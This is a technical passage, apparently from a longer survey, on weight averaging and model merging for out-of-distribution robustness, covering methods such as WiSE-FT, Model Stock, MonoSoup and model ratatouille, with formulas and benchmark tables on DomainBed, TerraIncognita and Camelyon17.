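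Weight averaging mixes the featurizers and classifiers separately, as in the two-layer model from *WARM*. A feature that both models learned therefore counts four times as much as one that only one learned. In a prediction ensemble, it counts twice as much. This favours the weight average if the shared features are mostly invariant. In a simulation where two models shared four invariant features and one spurious one, the weight average reached 99.9 per cent and the ensemble 98.9.

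The assumption that features break independently is optimistic. At a new camera location, the background, light and viewing angle change together, so several features may point to the same wrong class. The gain would then be smaller than the formula predicts.

### When the vote fails

Averaging can hurt if one model is much weaker. With n_v invariant and n_s spurious features, accuracy in the model of Lin and colleagues rises with

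t = [n_v + (1 − p) n_s] / √n_s,

which compares the expected lead of the right class with the scatter of the spurious votes. Two equally good models with no features in common raise t by a factor of √2. But take p = 0.9, a first model with 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, and a second with 20 other spurious features and no invariant ones. The first model alone has t = 7/√20 ≈ 1.57, and the average has t = 9/√40 ≈ 1.42.

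Averaging also fails when both models depend on the same spurious feature. Lin's group tested this with handwritten digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches. In one version, each patch's colour had its own link to the digit, giving 32 spurious features. In the other, all the patches had the same colour, giving only one. The table shows accuracy when each link broke with probability 0.8.

| Networks in the ensemble | 32 spurious features (%) | One spurious feature (%) |
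|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 27.8 |
| 16 | 64.9 | 27.8 |

These were prediction ensembles of small networks trained from random weights, so they test the voting argument but not weight averaging itself.

Averaging can fail in a third way, when one model is overconfident. If the model that uses fur in the dog example gave scores three times as large, the average would be 0.8 for "dog", 0.3 for "cow" and 0.9 for "camel", so the combined prediction would wrongly be "camel". Lin's group found this problem in WiSE-FT. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model was right on 37 per cent of the images, but its average confidence was above 70 per cent. So although the pre-trained model had wider margins under distribution shift when only the classifier had changed, a fully fine-tuned model still dominates some of the combined predictions.

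Their remedy, BANG, fine-tunes with two techniques that reduce the model's confidence. Label smoothing lowers the target for the right class below 100 per cent, and Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. For the ViT-B/16, BANG raised accuracy on the variants from WiSE-FT's 63.0 to 64.9 per cent and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged. The same techniques also improved the fine-tuned model alone, from 53.8 to 56.6 per cent on the variants, so the gain could have come from averaging in a better model. But Lin's group got nearly the same benefit by scaling down the weights of the ordinary fine-tuned model before averaging, which supports their explanation.

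### How this fits with variance

Lin's group present their theory as an alternative to the variance account because it shows that averaging reduces errors from spurious features, and researchers usually count such errors as bias. For model soups, the two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the formula from Ramé's group already counts errors from spurious features as variance when they vary from run to run.

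According to the theory, WiSE-FT has a further benefit because the pre-trained and fine-tuned models differ systematically, and each may consistently rely on its own spurious features. Averaging their weights can then weaken errors that would persist across any number of fine-tuning runs.

### The centre of the fine-tuned weights

In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) give a geometric reason for mixing in the pre-trained weights. They fine-tuned a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet 50 times with different random seeds. In each layer, all the runs ended at nearly the same distance from the pre-trained weights, and the angle between the weight changes of any two runs was also nearly the same. The fine-tuned weights therefore lie on a thin shell around a common centre, which the researchers estimated by averaging all 50 runs.

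| Weights | Distance from centre | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 13.1 | 79.7 | 46.4 |
| Average of 2 runs | 9.2 | 80.2 | 47.8 |
| Average of 3 runs | 7.4 | 80.4 | 48.2 |
| Average of 5 runs | 5.6 | 80.5 | 48.5 |
| Average of 50 runs | about 0 | 80.6 | 48.9 |
| Average of 2 runs, mixed with pre-trained weights | 7.6 | 80.3 | 50.4 |

Averaging more runs brings the weights closer to the centre, so the first five rows cannot show whether closeness itself helps. To test this, Jang and colleagues added random noise to the central weights. The noisy models had never been trained individually, but they were about as accurate on ImageNet as fine-tuned or averaged models at the same distance from the centre. So, at least on ImageNet, a model's distance from the centre seems to matter more than how its weights were produced.

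The last row of the table uses the pre-trained model as an anchor. Let ℓ be the distance from the pre-trained weights to each fine-tuned model in some layer, and ω the angle between the two changes. Measured from the pre-trained weights, the average of two runs has squared length ℓ²(1 + cos ω)/2, and its dot product with the centre is ℓ² cos ω. Dividing the second by the first gives the point on the line that is nearest to the centre:

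t = 2 cos ω / (1 + cos ω).

Here t is the weight on the average of the two runs, and 1 − t is the weight on the pre-trained model. At an angle of 60 degrees, t is 2/3. At 90 degrees it is 0, because the two runs then share no direction that could lead towards the centre. At 70 degrees, the angle implied by the DomainNet distances that Neyshabur's group measured, t is 0.51. Each layer gets its own t, and no validation data is needed. As the number of runs grows, t approaches 1 and the pre-trained model contributes less.

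However, closeness to the centre does not explain the OOD gain. The mixed model in the last row is further from the centre than the average of three runs, but it scores 2.2 points higher on the variants and even beats the average of 50 runs. As Jang's group merged more runs in this way, the merged model's distance from the centre fell from 7.6 to 5.2, but its accuracy on the variants also fell, from 50.4 to 49.8 per cent.

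Their maps of the test error suggest why. On a plane through the pre-trained model, one fine-tuned model and the centre, the lowest error on each ImageNet variant lies on the line between the pre-trained model and the centre. This point is near the centre for ImageNetV2 and much closer to the pre-trained model for harder shifts such as ImageNet-A. Averaging the weights of several runs brings them onto this line, but the best point along it depends on the shift, as the best α does for WiSE-FT.

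The full Model Stock method merges two runs after every epoch and continues training from the result. It reached 79.9 per cent on ImageNet and 51.0 on the variants. A uniform soup of 48 models reached 79.8 and 52.1, and a greedy soup reached 80.4 and 50.8. Model Stock comes close to both soups with far less training, but the uniform soup does better on the variants.

### A separate coefficient for strong and weak changes

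Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, need only one fine-tuned model. Their method, MonoSoup, takes the matrix of changes that fine-tuning made in each layer and splits it with a singular value decomposition. This writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength σ_i, in order from strongest to weakest. The method separates the strongest k patterns from the rest, either by a formula that sets k automatically or by taking just enough patterns to cover a fixed share of the total of the σ_i², such as 80 per cent. It then multiplies the weak part by

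λ_low = ρ + (1 − ρ) c

and the strong part by 1 − λ_low. Here ρ = (σ_{k+1}/σ_1)² compares the strongest of the weak patterns with the strongest overall, and c² is the weak part's share of the total of the σ_i².

Suppose the strengths are 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 22, and the first two patterns cover 20/22, or 91 per cent, so k = 2 under the 80 per cent rule. Then ρ = 1/16, c = √(2/22) ≈ 0.30 and λ_low ≈ 0.35. MonoSoup keeps 65 per cent of the strong changes and 35 per cent of the weak ones, whereas WiSE-FT would use the same α for both. Since MonoSoup's two coefficients add up to 1, it always shrinks each layer's change, which moves the model back towards its pre-trained start.

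For small tasks, the weak patterns are mostly noise and can be deleted with little harm. But when Abdollahpoorrostam's group deleted them from models fine-tuned on ImageNet, accuracy fell on both ImageNet and its variants, even when the group kept 95 per cent of the total.

MonoSoup was tested on the 70 ViT-B/32 models from the model soups experiments that started from a linear probe. For four of these models, the table gives accuracy on ImageNet and then on its variants. The WiSE-FT results use the α with the best accuracy on the variants, and choosing it requires OOD labels.

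| Fine-tuned model | Unchanged (%) | WiSE-FT, best α (%) | MonoSoup, automatic (%) | MonoSoup, 80 per cent rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on ImageNet | 80.4 / 48.0 | 78.7 / 49.1 | 80.3 / 48.9 | 80.0 / 50.0 |
| Worst on ImageNet | 75.0 / 38.6 | 78.0 / 45.8 | 77.4 / 45.2 | 77.8 / 46.5 |
| Best on variants | 78.1 / 50.7 | 78.1 / 51.5 | 78.2 / 50.9 | 78.3 / 51.6 |
| Worst on variants | 76.5 / 36.7 | 77.1 / 45.2 | 78.0 / 42.8 | 78.6 / 44.2 |

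The paper compares WiSE-FT with the version of MonoSoup that uses the 80 per cent rule, which scores higher than WiSE-FT on the ImageNet variants for three of the four models. The automatic version, which the paper promotes as free of hyperparameters, scores lower than WiSE-FT on the variants for all four models, but higher on ImageNet for three. MonoSoup's main advantage over WiSE-FT is therefore that it reduces ID accuracy less.

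The paper's title also overstates its results. A uniform soup of all 70 models scored 79.9 per cent on ImageNet and 51.4 on the variants, while a greedy soup scored 81.0 and 50.7. MonoSoup with the 80 per cent rule slightly exceeds both on the variants, but only when it starts from the model with the best OOD accuracy, which an engineer cannot identify without OOD labels. When it starts from the model with the best ImageNet accuracy, it scores 1.4 points below the uniform soup on the variants, and the automatic version scores 2.5 points below.

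A single fine-tuned model compares better with a soup when fine-tuning starts from CLIP's zero-shot classifier. Applied to one such model, MonoSoup reached 78.9 per cent on ImageNet and 53.1 on the variants, while WiSE-FT reached 78.8 and 52.5. A uniform soup of 48 models reached 79.7 and 52.0, so it was more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate than both methods on the variants. Returning part of the way to a strong pre-trained model can therefore improve accuracy on unfamiliar images more than averaging dozens of fine-tuned models.

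Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also applied MonoSoup to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model fine-tuned on mathematics problems in English. Fine-tuning had lowered its mean score on school mathematics in eight languages from 32.6 to 30.6 per cent, and MonoSoup raised it to 33.8 per cent. The gains were smaller for a version trained with low-rank adapters, because the changes these make contain few patterns for the method to reweight.

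## Averaging models first fine-tuned on different tasks

The runs in a model soup all start from the same weights, which limits how different they can become. Many people publish versions of popular pre-trained models that they have fine-tuned for other tasks. In the model ratatouille paper, Ramé and colleagues start the runs in a soup from different versions of this kind. This works only if the runs still end up linearly connected.

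### Two hypotheses about connectivity

Let φ_pt be the pre-trained featurizer, and let φ_a and φ_b be two copies of it, each fine-tuned on a different auxiliary task. Let w be a linear probe of φ_pt on the target task. Ramé and colleagues state two hypotheses:

1. The networks (w, φ_a) and (w, φ_b) are linearly mode connected.
2. If fine-tuning on the target task takes these two connected starts to θ_a and θ_b, then θ_a and θ_b are linearly mode connected too.

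Here, models are "connected" if they pass the strict test, which uses the blended accuracy of the two endpoint models as its baseline. The researchers expect both hypotheses to hold when the pre-training, auxiliary and target tasks are similar enough and the hyperparameters are mild. They don't say how to measure whether tasks are "similar enough", so one can always explain a failure by saying the tasks were too different.

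Both hypotheses were tested on held-out domains. Before training on the target task, accuracy along the line between the weights of two auxiliary featurizers stayed above the weighted average of their individual accuracies, and usually rose in the middle. After fine-tuning on the target task, the models were also linearly connected in most cases. The exceptions were one VLCS domain, and two target tasks far from ImageNet when one of the auxiliary tasks was also far from ImageNet.

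These results suggest an *inheritance property*: if two starting points are connected, the models trained from them will be too. In most cases this held even when each starting point had been trained on two auxiliary tasks in a row. Ramé and colleagues propose inheritance tentatively, based on their experiments, and leave its analysis to future work.

Inheritance doesn't hold for all networks. The copies that Frankle's group split at the very start of training began with identical weights, so they were trivially connected, but they had a barrier between them after training. On the two distant target tasks, the starting models were also connected but the final models were not. Inheritance probably requires fine-tuning to stay in the region around the pre-trained weights.

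*Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) gave earlier evidence of connectivity across tasks. It reports low loss on the straight line between a network trained on two tasks together and a network trained on them in sequence, if the two networks share a starting point.

### The recipe in practice

Model ratatouille fine-tunes copies of φ_pt on auxiliary tasks, attaches the same linear probe w to each, fine-tunes them separately on the target task and averages the resulting weights. It also includes φ_pt without auxiliary training as a starting point, to preserve its general knowledge, much as in WiSE-FT. In the experiments, featurizers from auxiliary tasks stayed frozen for the first 200 steps on the target task so that the classifier could adapt before the features changed.

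The pool of initialisations does not depend on the target task, so the same pool works for many tasks. If the auxiliary models already exist, the method needs no more compute than an ordinary hyperparameter search.

### Averaging before or after the target task

Besides fusing, which averages the auxiliary models before the target task, there is *inter-training*, which fine-tunes on one auxiliary task and then on the target task. If Train(θ, T) stands for the weights that result from training on task T from the start θ, the three methods are

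- inter-training: Train(Train(θ_pt, T_i), T)
- fusing: Train(Σ λ_i Train(θ_pt, T_i), T)
- ratatouille: (1/M) Σ Train(Train(θ_pt, T_i), T).

Choshen, Venezian and colleagues (2022) introduced fusing in *Fusing finetuned models for better pretraining* and tested it on English text classification with a small T5 model. On a general collection of tasks, fine-tuning reached 63.8 per cent from the pre-trained model, 68.1 from a fused model and 72.8 after inter-training. They chose the largest dataset for inter-training, which earlier work had found to be the best choice. With weight decay, fine-tuning reached 61.6 per cent from the pre-trained model, 61.7 after inter-training and 65.1 from a fused model.

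Choshen's group conclude that starting from a fused model is consistently better than starting from the pre-trained model, but their results on Twitter tasks don't support this. Starting from fused models gave scores of 52.9 to 54.7 per cent, depending on which models were fused, compared with 55.7 per cent for the pre-trained model.

Ramé and colleagues argue that fusing averages too early. It reduces the auxiliary models to a single start, which destroys most of their diversity before the target task can benefit from it. A simple calculation separates two parts of this argument. Suppose that training on the target task turns a start s into

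A s + b + ε,

where A and b are the same for every run and ε is the noise of that run. A network that is linear in its weights behaves roughly like this under squared error. Let s̄ be the mean of the M starts. One run from the fused start ends at A s̄ + b + ε. Ratatouille ends at A s̄ + b + ε̄, where ε̄ is the mean of M noise terms and has 1/M of the variance.

In this linear case, ratatouille does better only because it averages M runs, and a soup of M runs from the fused start would do equally well. Averaging last has a further advantage only if training is non-linear, so that runs from different starts learn different features. Ramé's group did not test a soup of fused runs, which would have shown how large that advantage is.

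### Results on DomainBed

As in the DiWA experiments, each method used 20 ResNet-50 runs per data split. For each target dataset, the auxiliary tasks were the other four DomainBed datasets. Four runs started from each auxiliary model and four directly from ImageNet weights. For fusing, each of the 20 runs started from its own random mixture of these five sets of weights. The last column of the table also includes VLCS and TerraIncognita.

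| Method | Models used | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | Mean of all five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | best 1 of 20 | 85.9 | 69.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
| Inter-training | best 1 of 20 | 89.0 | 69.9 | 44.5 | 65.6 |
| Fusing | best 1 of 20 | 88.0 | 71.5 | 44.4 | 65.8 |
| Uniform soup | 20 | 88.7 | 72.1 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
| Prediction ensemble of inter-trained models | 20 | 89.2 | 72.7 | 47.2 | 67.8 |
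| Ratatouille, uniform | 20 | 89.5 | 73.1 | 47.5 | 68.1 |
| Ratatouille, greedy | up to 20 | 90.5 | 73.4 | 47.7 | 67.9 |

Ratatouille's lead of more than 2 points over inter-training and fusing comes mostly from averaging, because those two methods each kept a single run. Its lead over the uniform soup, which isolates the effect of starting from models fine-tuned on different tasks, is 0.5 points.

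Inter-training alone brought no average improvement, because it gained 3 points on PACS but lost about as much on camera-trap photographs. Ratatouille kept the gain without the loss, so its users don't have to know in advance which auxiliary tasks will help.

With uniform averaging, ratatouille beat the soup by 0.8 points on PACS and 1.0 on OfficeHome, but by only 0.1 on DomainNet. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the starting weights matter less when the target dataset is large and training is long. Training ran for 15,000 steps on DomainNet and 5,000 on the others. The four auxiliary datasets together also have only about a tenth as many images as DomainNet.

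The choice of data splits probably doesn't explain the half-point gain. The researchers repeated everything on three random splits and give the spread for each dataset. If these spreads are independent, the uncertainty in the difference between the two means is about 0.17 points, a third of the gain.

The variation between datasets is a bigger problem. PACS and OfficeHome account for three quarters of the total gain, while the other three datasets gain 0.2 points on average. With 60 models from all three splits, ratatouille's lead over the soup shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3 points, and it falls slightly behind on VLCS. These results are consistent with a gain of anywhere from zero to about one point on a new target task.

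Averaging checkpoints during the auxiliary training gave better starting points for the later fine-tuning. It raised the accuracy of inter-training from 65.6 to 66.1 per cent, but that of ratatouille only from 68.1 to 68.2 per cent.

### Diversity, longer training or familiar styles

Ramé and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity among the averaged models. On the art domain of OfficeHome, they compared models that started directly from ImageNet pre-training with models that had first trained on DomainNet. Two models' errors differed more when the models had different starting points than when they shared one, and this gap lasted through all 5,000 training steps.

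In an experiment that varied the share of models first fine-tuned on DomainNet, the average was most accurate when that share was about half. With only two models, the best average combined one with this step and one without. If DomainNet only provided a better starting point, an average of only models fine-tuned on it first should have been the most accurate.

Ratatouille's advantage could also come from longer training, since inter-trained models have had more of it. To test this, the researchers trained soups for longer on the same art domain. The soups never matched ratatouille, although the gap narrowed in very long runs. This rules out extra steps on the target images as the explanation, but the extra images in the auxiliary datasets could still be responsible.

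The auxiliary runs trained on every domain of their datasets. DomainNet contains paintings, clip art and sketches, so a run fine-tuned on it first had already trained on images in the style of a supposedly unseen domain. Inter-training raised accuracy on the sketches in PACS by 5.5 points and on its cartoons by 4.7, but on its photos by only 0.1. On OfficeHome, ratatouille beat the soup by 1.4 points on art and 2.1 on clip art, but by only 0.4 on product pictures and 0.1 on photos. Familiarity with the style probably explains part of these gains, but it can't easily explain why an even mix of starting points did best.

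*Self-Soupervision* (Fuller, Green and Shelhamer, 2026) created different starting points for fine-tuning without extra images. The researchers took a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet and trained four copies further on the same images, each with a different self-supervised loss, which needs no labels. One of these losses, for example, trains the network to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. After fine-tuning on ImageNet with labels, the four models were linearly connected. They tested 64 mixtures of the models' weights on eight test sets. On every test set, the best model was a mixture and the worst was one of the four originals. The largest gains, about 3 points, came on artificially corrupted images, from roughly equal mixtures.

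The gains were smaller than those from other soups. The table shows results for uniform averages on ImageNet-C and LAION-C, two sets of corrupted images, and on the paintings and toys in ImageNet-R.

| Uniform average | ImageNet-C (%) | LAION-C (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soup | 30.9 | 22.1 | 30.1 |
| Soup from one self-supervised start | 31.4 | 21.5 | 29.9 |
| Soup from four self-supervised starts | 32.3 | 22.9 | 30.2 |

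Using different starting points helped with corruption but hardly with renditions. But the soup from four starting points also contained more models, 16 rather than the four in the soup from one starting point. This raises the factor (M − 1)/M in the variance formula from 0.75 to 0.94, which could account for much of the difference.

Fuller and colleagues also built a ratatouille, using four labelled auxiliary datasets and again 16 models. It matched their own soup on both LAION-C, at 22.9 per cent, and ordinary ImageNet images. So varying the training loss can replace varying the labelled dataset, and the benefit does not require extra images. They call the original half-point gain "modest".

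These experiments also extend the evidence to transformers. Ramé's group had checked connectivity for one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and found that models first fine-tuned on different auxiliary tasks were linearly connected, but they did not compare ratatouille with a model soup for that architecture.

### Cross-task linearity

A property of the features may explain why models tuned on different tasks can be connected. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, call it *cross-task linearity*. Let f_ℓ(θ) be the features after layer ℓ of a network with weights θ. Two fine-tuned models have the property if, for every layer and every α between 0 and 1,

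f_ℓ(α θ_i + (1 − α) θ_j) ≈ α f_ℓ(θ_i) + (1 − α) f_ℓ(θ_j).

This extends layerwise linear feature connectivity to models fine-tuned on different tasks. It is also stricter, because the older definition allowed the two sides to differ by a scale factor.

Cross-task linearity can hold where linear mode connectivity fails. A model fine-tuned on digits and one fine-tuned on satellite photographs usually have very different losses on either task, so they don't meet the usual condition for linear mode connectivity, which is comparable loss. Zhou and colleagues compared features instead, in small image networks, vision transformers and T5. The features of the weight-interpolated model had nearly the same direction and length as the interpolation of the two models' features, even though the two models' features differed.

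Ramé's hypothesis about the starts then follows, at least for loss. If both featurizers carry the same linear classifier w, the scores at any point on the line are approximately

α w·φ_a(x) + (1 − α) w·φ_b(x),

which is a blend of the two models' scores, so a convex loss can have no barrier. The same reasoning would cover the final models if the property survived the second round of fine-tuning, but Zhou's group did not test models tuned on two tasks in turn.

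In their tests on a small ResNet, the property became stronger with longer pre-training and when they replaced some fine-tuning images with pre-training images. Making the two fine-tuning tasks more alike had little effect. This agrees with the rule Ramé and colleagues drew from their failures, that the final models stay connected if either the auxiliary or the target task is close enough to the pre-training task.

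Zhou and colleagues also prove a bound for a single output. Apart from higher-order terms, the gap between the two sides is at most

½ α(1 − α) λ_max ‖θ_i − θ_j‖²,

where λ_max limits the curvature of the output near the pre-trained weights. The dependence on squared distance is the same as in the Taylor argument from the DiWA paper. All the measurements used test data from tasks on which the models had trained. The approximation may be worse on an unseen domain if the curvature is higher there.

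The approximation can hold even if the network is not linear around its pre-trained weights. In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) took CLIP models tuned on one task and added a fifth of the weight change from another task. They compared the actual change in the outputs with a first-order prediction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine was 0.12 when the prediction used the slopes at the pre-trained weights and 0.95 when it used the slopes at the tuned model. Most of the change in these slopes happened within the first 50 steps of fine-tuning.

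For complete merges of several tasks, the prediction from the tuned model fell to between 0.67 and 0.79, so cross-task linearity is only a rough description over such distances. The linear calculation for fusing is therefore also unrealistic. If early fine-tuning changes how a network responds to later weight changes, different starting points can lead to different features, and averaging last can preserve more than fusing does.

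### Merging studies and unseen domains

Most research on merging tests whether one model can keep the skills of several, so it provides only indirect evidence about unseen domains. Studies also disagree about which models merge well. *Will it Merge?* (2026) reports that how well a model merges depends mainly on what the base model already knew about the task and hardly on the other models in the merge. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) instead examines how the predictors of success change with the merging method and the partner model.

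According to *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026), some combinations of language models fail under every merging method. Failure correlated strongly with incompatible internal representations and barely with conflicts between the weights. Such failures are a more direct risk for fusing, which averages the auxiliary models as they are, than for Ratatouille, which first trains each of them on the same target task. That training may make their representations more compatible.

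Chaves, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging*, fine-tuned a separate CLIP model on each training domain, merged the models, and tested the result on the domain they had left out of training. The models all shared the same task and differed only in domain. The merging method, SCORE, expresses the models' weight changes in a common set of directions and removes unusually large interactions between those directions.

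| Small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) | OfficeHome (%) | DomainNet (%) | Mean of eight datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 79.8 | 56.1 | 55.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 66.7 | 5.4 | 42.5 |
| SCORE | 84.2 | 58.7 | 65.7 |

A prediction ensemble of the same models averaged 64.6 per cent, so merging was again slightly better than ensembling. More than three quarters of SCORE's gain over the untuned model comes from camera traps and two medical datasets, on which CLIP does badly without fine-tuning.

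Task arithmetic adds up the models' weight changes, and Chaves and colleagues applied it without scaling down the sum. On DomainNet they combined five models, so task arithmetic moved the weights five times as far from their pre-trained values as a plain average would have. Its collapse there is therefore not evidence against averaging. Their comparison did not include a plain average, so it is unclear how much of SCORE's gain requires its extra steps.

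They also found that the weight changes for different domains of one task overlap more than those for different tasks, and they treat this overlap as a source of conflict. It is a problem when the changes are summed, because a shared change is then counted once for every model. Averaging keeps a shared change at its original size, so the overlap is probably harmless in a soup.

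## Distant target tasks: camera traps and histopathology

Night photographs from a fixed camera and stained slices of lymph node look little like ImageNet pictures, and weight averaging has had mixed results on them. Ramé and colleagues' model ratatouille paper says that, for a good weight average, the models must be individually accurate, make different errors and have compatible weights. Each condition can fail separately. Incompatible weights produce a barrier on the line between two models. Models that make the same errors may have no barrier between them, but averaging them gains little. If an auxiliary task has made the models worse, averaging them may only make up for that loss.

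### Barriers after training on cell images

To find the limits of their method, Ramé and colleagues chose an auxiliary dataset far from all the others, RxRx1, which contains microscope images of treated cells. They fine-tuned some models on RxRx1 and others on more ordinary datasets, then fine-tuned them all on a target task. Finally, they tested models made by interpolating between the weights of the two kinds.

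With OfficeHome as the target, the model first tuned on RxRx1 remained connected to the others, and mixing it in could even help. With TerraIncognita or Camelyon17 as the target, a barrier appeared, although the starting models had been connected. Combining three models instead of two led to the same failures.

They conclude that the final models stay connected as long as either the auxiliary task or the target task is similar enough to the pre-training task. They suspect that this similarity keeps training from distorting the features and from leaving the region that the models share.

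A rough calculation shows why such a rule is plausible. Suppose that the auxiliary task moves the weights a distance a and the target task then moves them a distance t. If every start responded to the target task in the same way, all runs would receive the same change and end up no further apart than they began. But the response depends on the start. If it changes in proportion to a, the runs drift apart by an extra amount of about

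k · a · t,

where k is a constant. The product stays small if either distance is small. With k = 1, two short moves of length 1 add a distance of 1, a long move of length 3 and a short one add 3, and two long moves add 9. Ramé and colleagues did not report these distances, so this is only a sketch. It would also explain why ordinary soups can stay connected on a distant target, as the fine-tuned chest X-ray models did, since their runs have no auxiliary stage and a is zero.

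Without a measure of similarity, the rule is hard to apply. ImageNet includes many animal classes, so someone could have judged camera-trap photographs similar to it and predicted no barrier. The experiments suggest a possible measure, which is how well each auxiliary featurizer scores with the shared linear probe before training on the target task. On OfficeHome, the featurizer trained on DomainNet scored highest, followed by those trained on TerraIncognita and then RxRx1. A low score means that auxiliary training has changed features that the probe relies on. Nobody has established how low a score has to be before a barrier appears.

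### An exception among ordinary photographs

VLCS consists of four collections of ordinary photographs, so under the rule, models fine-tuned on it should stay connected. They do on three of the four domains, but on the fourth, LabelMe, Ramé and colleagues found a barrier even without RxRx1. They list this as a separate exception and do not explain it.

The table compares accuracy on LabelMe with the mean over the other three domains. The results for methods without auxiliary tasks come from the DiWA experiments.

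| Method | LabelMe (%) | Other three domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 64.4 | 82.8 |
| Moving average along one run | 62.9 | 83.8 |
| Prediction ensemble of 20 | 64.9 | 83.0 |
| Uniform soup of 5 | 63.8 | 83.1 |
| Uniform soup of 20 | 62.8 | 83.7 |
| Uniform soup of 60 | 62.4 | 83.9 |
| Prediction ensemble of 20 inter-trained models | 64.7 | 83.8 |
| Ratatouille, uniform, 20 models | 60.8 | 84.4 |

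Every weight average is worse than the single model on LabelMe and better on the other three domains. The mean over all of VLCS obscures this: ratatouille and the soup of 20 differ by only 0.1 points, because ratatouille's gains on those three domains nearly cancel its 2-point loss on LabelMe.

The ensemble of inter-trained models uses the same 20 networks as ratatouille and scores 3.9 points higher on LabelMe, so the individual models do not explain ratatouille's lower score. The weight average does not behave like an ensemble here, which means the second premise of the argument for averaging does not hold.

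The two-layer model from *WARM* suggests one possible reason. In that model, a weight average gives less weight than an ensemble to features that only some runs learn. If each run learns a feature with probability p, the feature's mean weight in an average of M runs is

p² + p(1 − p)/M,

which falls as M grows. For p = 0.3, the feature's weight is 0.13 with 5 models, 0.10 with 20 and 0.09 with 60, while in an ensemble it stays at 0.3. If LabelMe depends on features that only some runs learn, larger soups should do worse and ensembles should not, which is the pattern in the table. This remains a conjecture, and it does not obviously explain why averaging along a single run also lowered accuracy.

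Similarity to the pre-training task therefore does not guarantee connectivity on an unseen domain. The rule refers to tasks, but connectivity fails on LabelMe and holds on the other domains of the same task.

### Small and uneven gains on camera traps

The table gives accuracy at each of TerraIncognita's four camera locations when that location was held out of training. All runs started from a linear probe.

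| Method | L100 | L38 | L43 | L46 | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 59.9 | 46.9 | 54.6 | 40.1 | 50.4 |
| Moving average along one run | 54.6 | 48.6 | 59.9 | 42.7 | 51.4 |
| Prediction ensemble of 20 | 55.6 | 45.4 | 61.0 | 41.3 | 50.8 |
| Greedy soup | 58.5 | 48.2 | 58.5 | 41.1 | 51.6 |
| Uniform soup of 20 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 59.9 | 39.8 | 51.4 |
| Inter-training | 49.9 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 37.9 | 46.7 |
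| Fusing | 52.8 | 43.2 | 55.2 | 35.5 | 46.7 |
| Ratatouille, greedy | 54.0 | 47.7 | 57.3 | 37.9 | 49.2 |
| Ratatouille, uniform | 57.9 | 50.1 | 59.8 | 38.9 | 51.8 |
| Ratatouille with iWildCam | 59.8 | 50.3 | 60.0 | 41.4 | 52.9 |

The uniform soup beat the single model by 1.0 point on average, removing only 2 per cent of the single model's errors, compared with about 20 per cent on PACS. The soup gained 5.3 points at L43 and 2.5 at L38, but lost 3.6 at L100 and 0.3 at L46.

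Much of this gain could be chance. At L100 the single model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.2 points over three splits of the data. If the splits are independent, the uncertainty in the difference between the two four-location means is about 1.1 points, as large as the gain. Averaging the weights hardly raised the four-location mean, but it made the mean more consistent across splits, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points compared with 1.8 for the single model.

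The soup's apparent gain also depends on the baseline. Ramé and colleagues quote an older DomainBed result of 46.1 per cent for plain fine-tuning. Against that figure, the soup would seem to gain 5.3 points, but most of that gain comes from milder hyperparameters and the linear probe.

The gain is probably so small because the models share many of their errors. With only three cameras to learn from, every run may rely on the same few backgrounds. A barrier cannot explain the small gain, because the prediction ensemble does not need compatible weights and gained only 0.4 points. Averaging weights across separate runs was also no better than averaging weights along a single run.

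Incompatible weights did matter when the runs started from a random classifier. The uniform soup scored only 48.9 per cent, against 48.3 for the single model. An ensemble of the same runs scored 51.0, so the poor runs that Ramé's group blame cannot fully explain the soup's low score. The weights of those poor runs were probably also too far from the other runs' weights to average well. Starting from a linear probe raised the soup's score to 51.4 per cent and slightly lowered the ensemble's.

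### Auxiliary tasks that do harm

Inter-training and fusing both scored 3.7 points below plain fine-tuning on TerraIncognita. Ramé and colleagues attribute this to the auxiliary tasks, which had little in common with photographs of wild animals.

Accuracy on familiar cameras did not reveal the problem. Inter-training could have selected one of the four runs without an auxiliary task, but the runs with the best ID validation accuracy did badly at new locations. Greedy ratatouille, which uses the same validation data, also did worse than the uniform version.

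Uniform averaging repaired the damage, even though 16 of ratatouille's 20 models came from the auxiliary tasks. Much of the harm must therefore have differed between runs, since averaging cannot remove an error that every model makes. As on OfficeHome, starting from different tasks made the models' errors much more diverse. But here the individual models were also worse, which may be why ratatouille beat the soup by only 0.4 points.

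An auxiliary task closer to the target helped more. When Ramé's group used the camera-trap photographs of iWildCam, ratatouille reached 52.9 per cent, 1.5 points more than the soup and 1.1 more than with the DomainBed tasks. Nearly all of the 1.1-point gain came from L100 and L46, the two locations where the soup had lost accuracy.

The paper does not report how a single model performs after training on iWildCam, or how much this result varies between data splits. A single network trained on many more camera-trap photographs might have improved by a similar amount. The experiment supports using a related auxiliary task, but does not show that averaging becomes more useful when the task is related.

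### Soups on hospital slides

For Camelyon17, Ramé and colleagues trained on four of the five hospitals and tested on the fifth, repeating this for each hospital.

| Method | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, uniform | 96.4 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 94.2 | 90.4 | 94.3 |
| Ratatouille, uniform | 97.1 | 94.4 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 90.5 | 94.6 |
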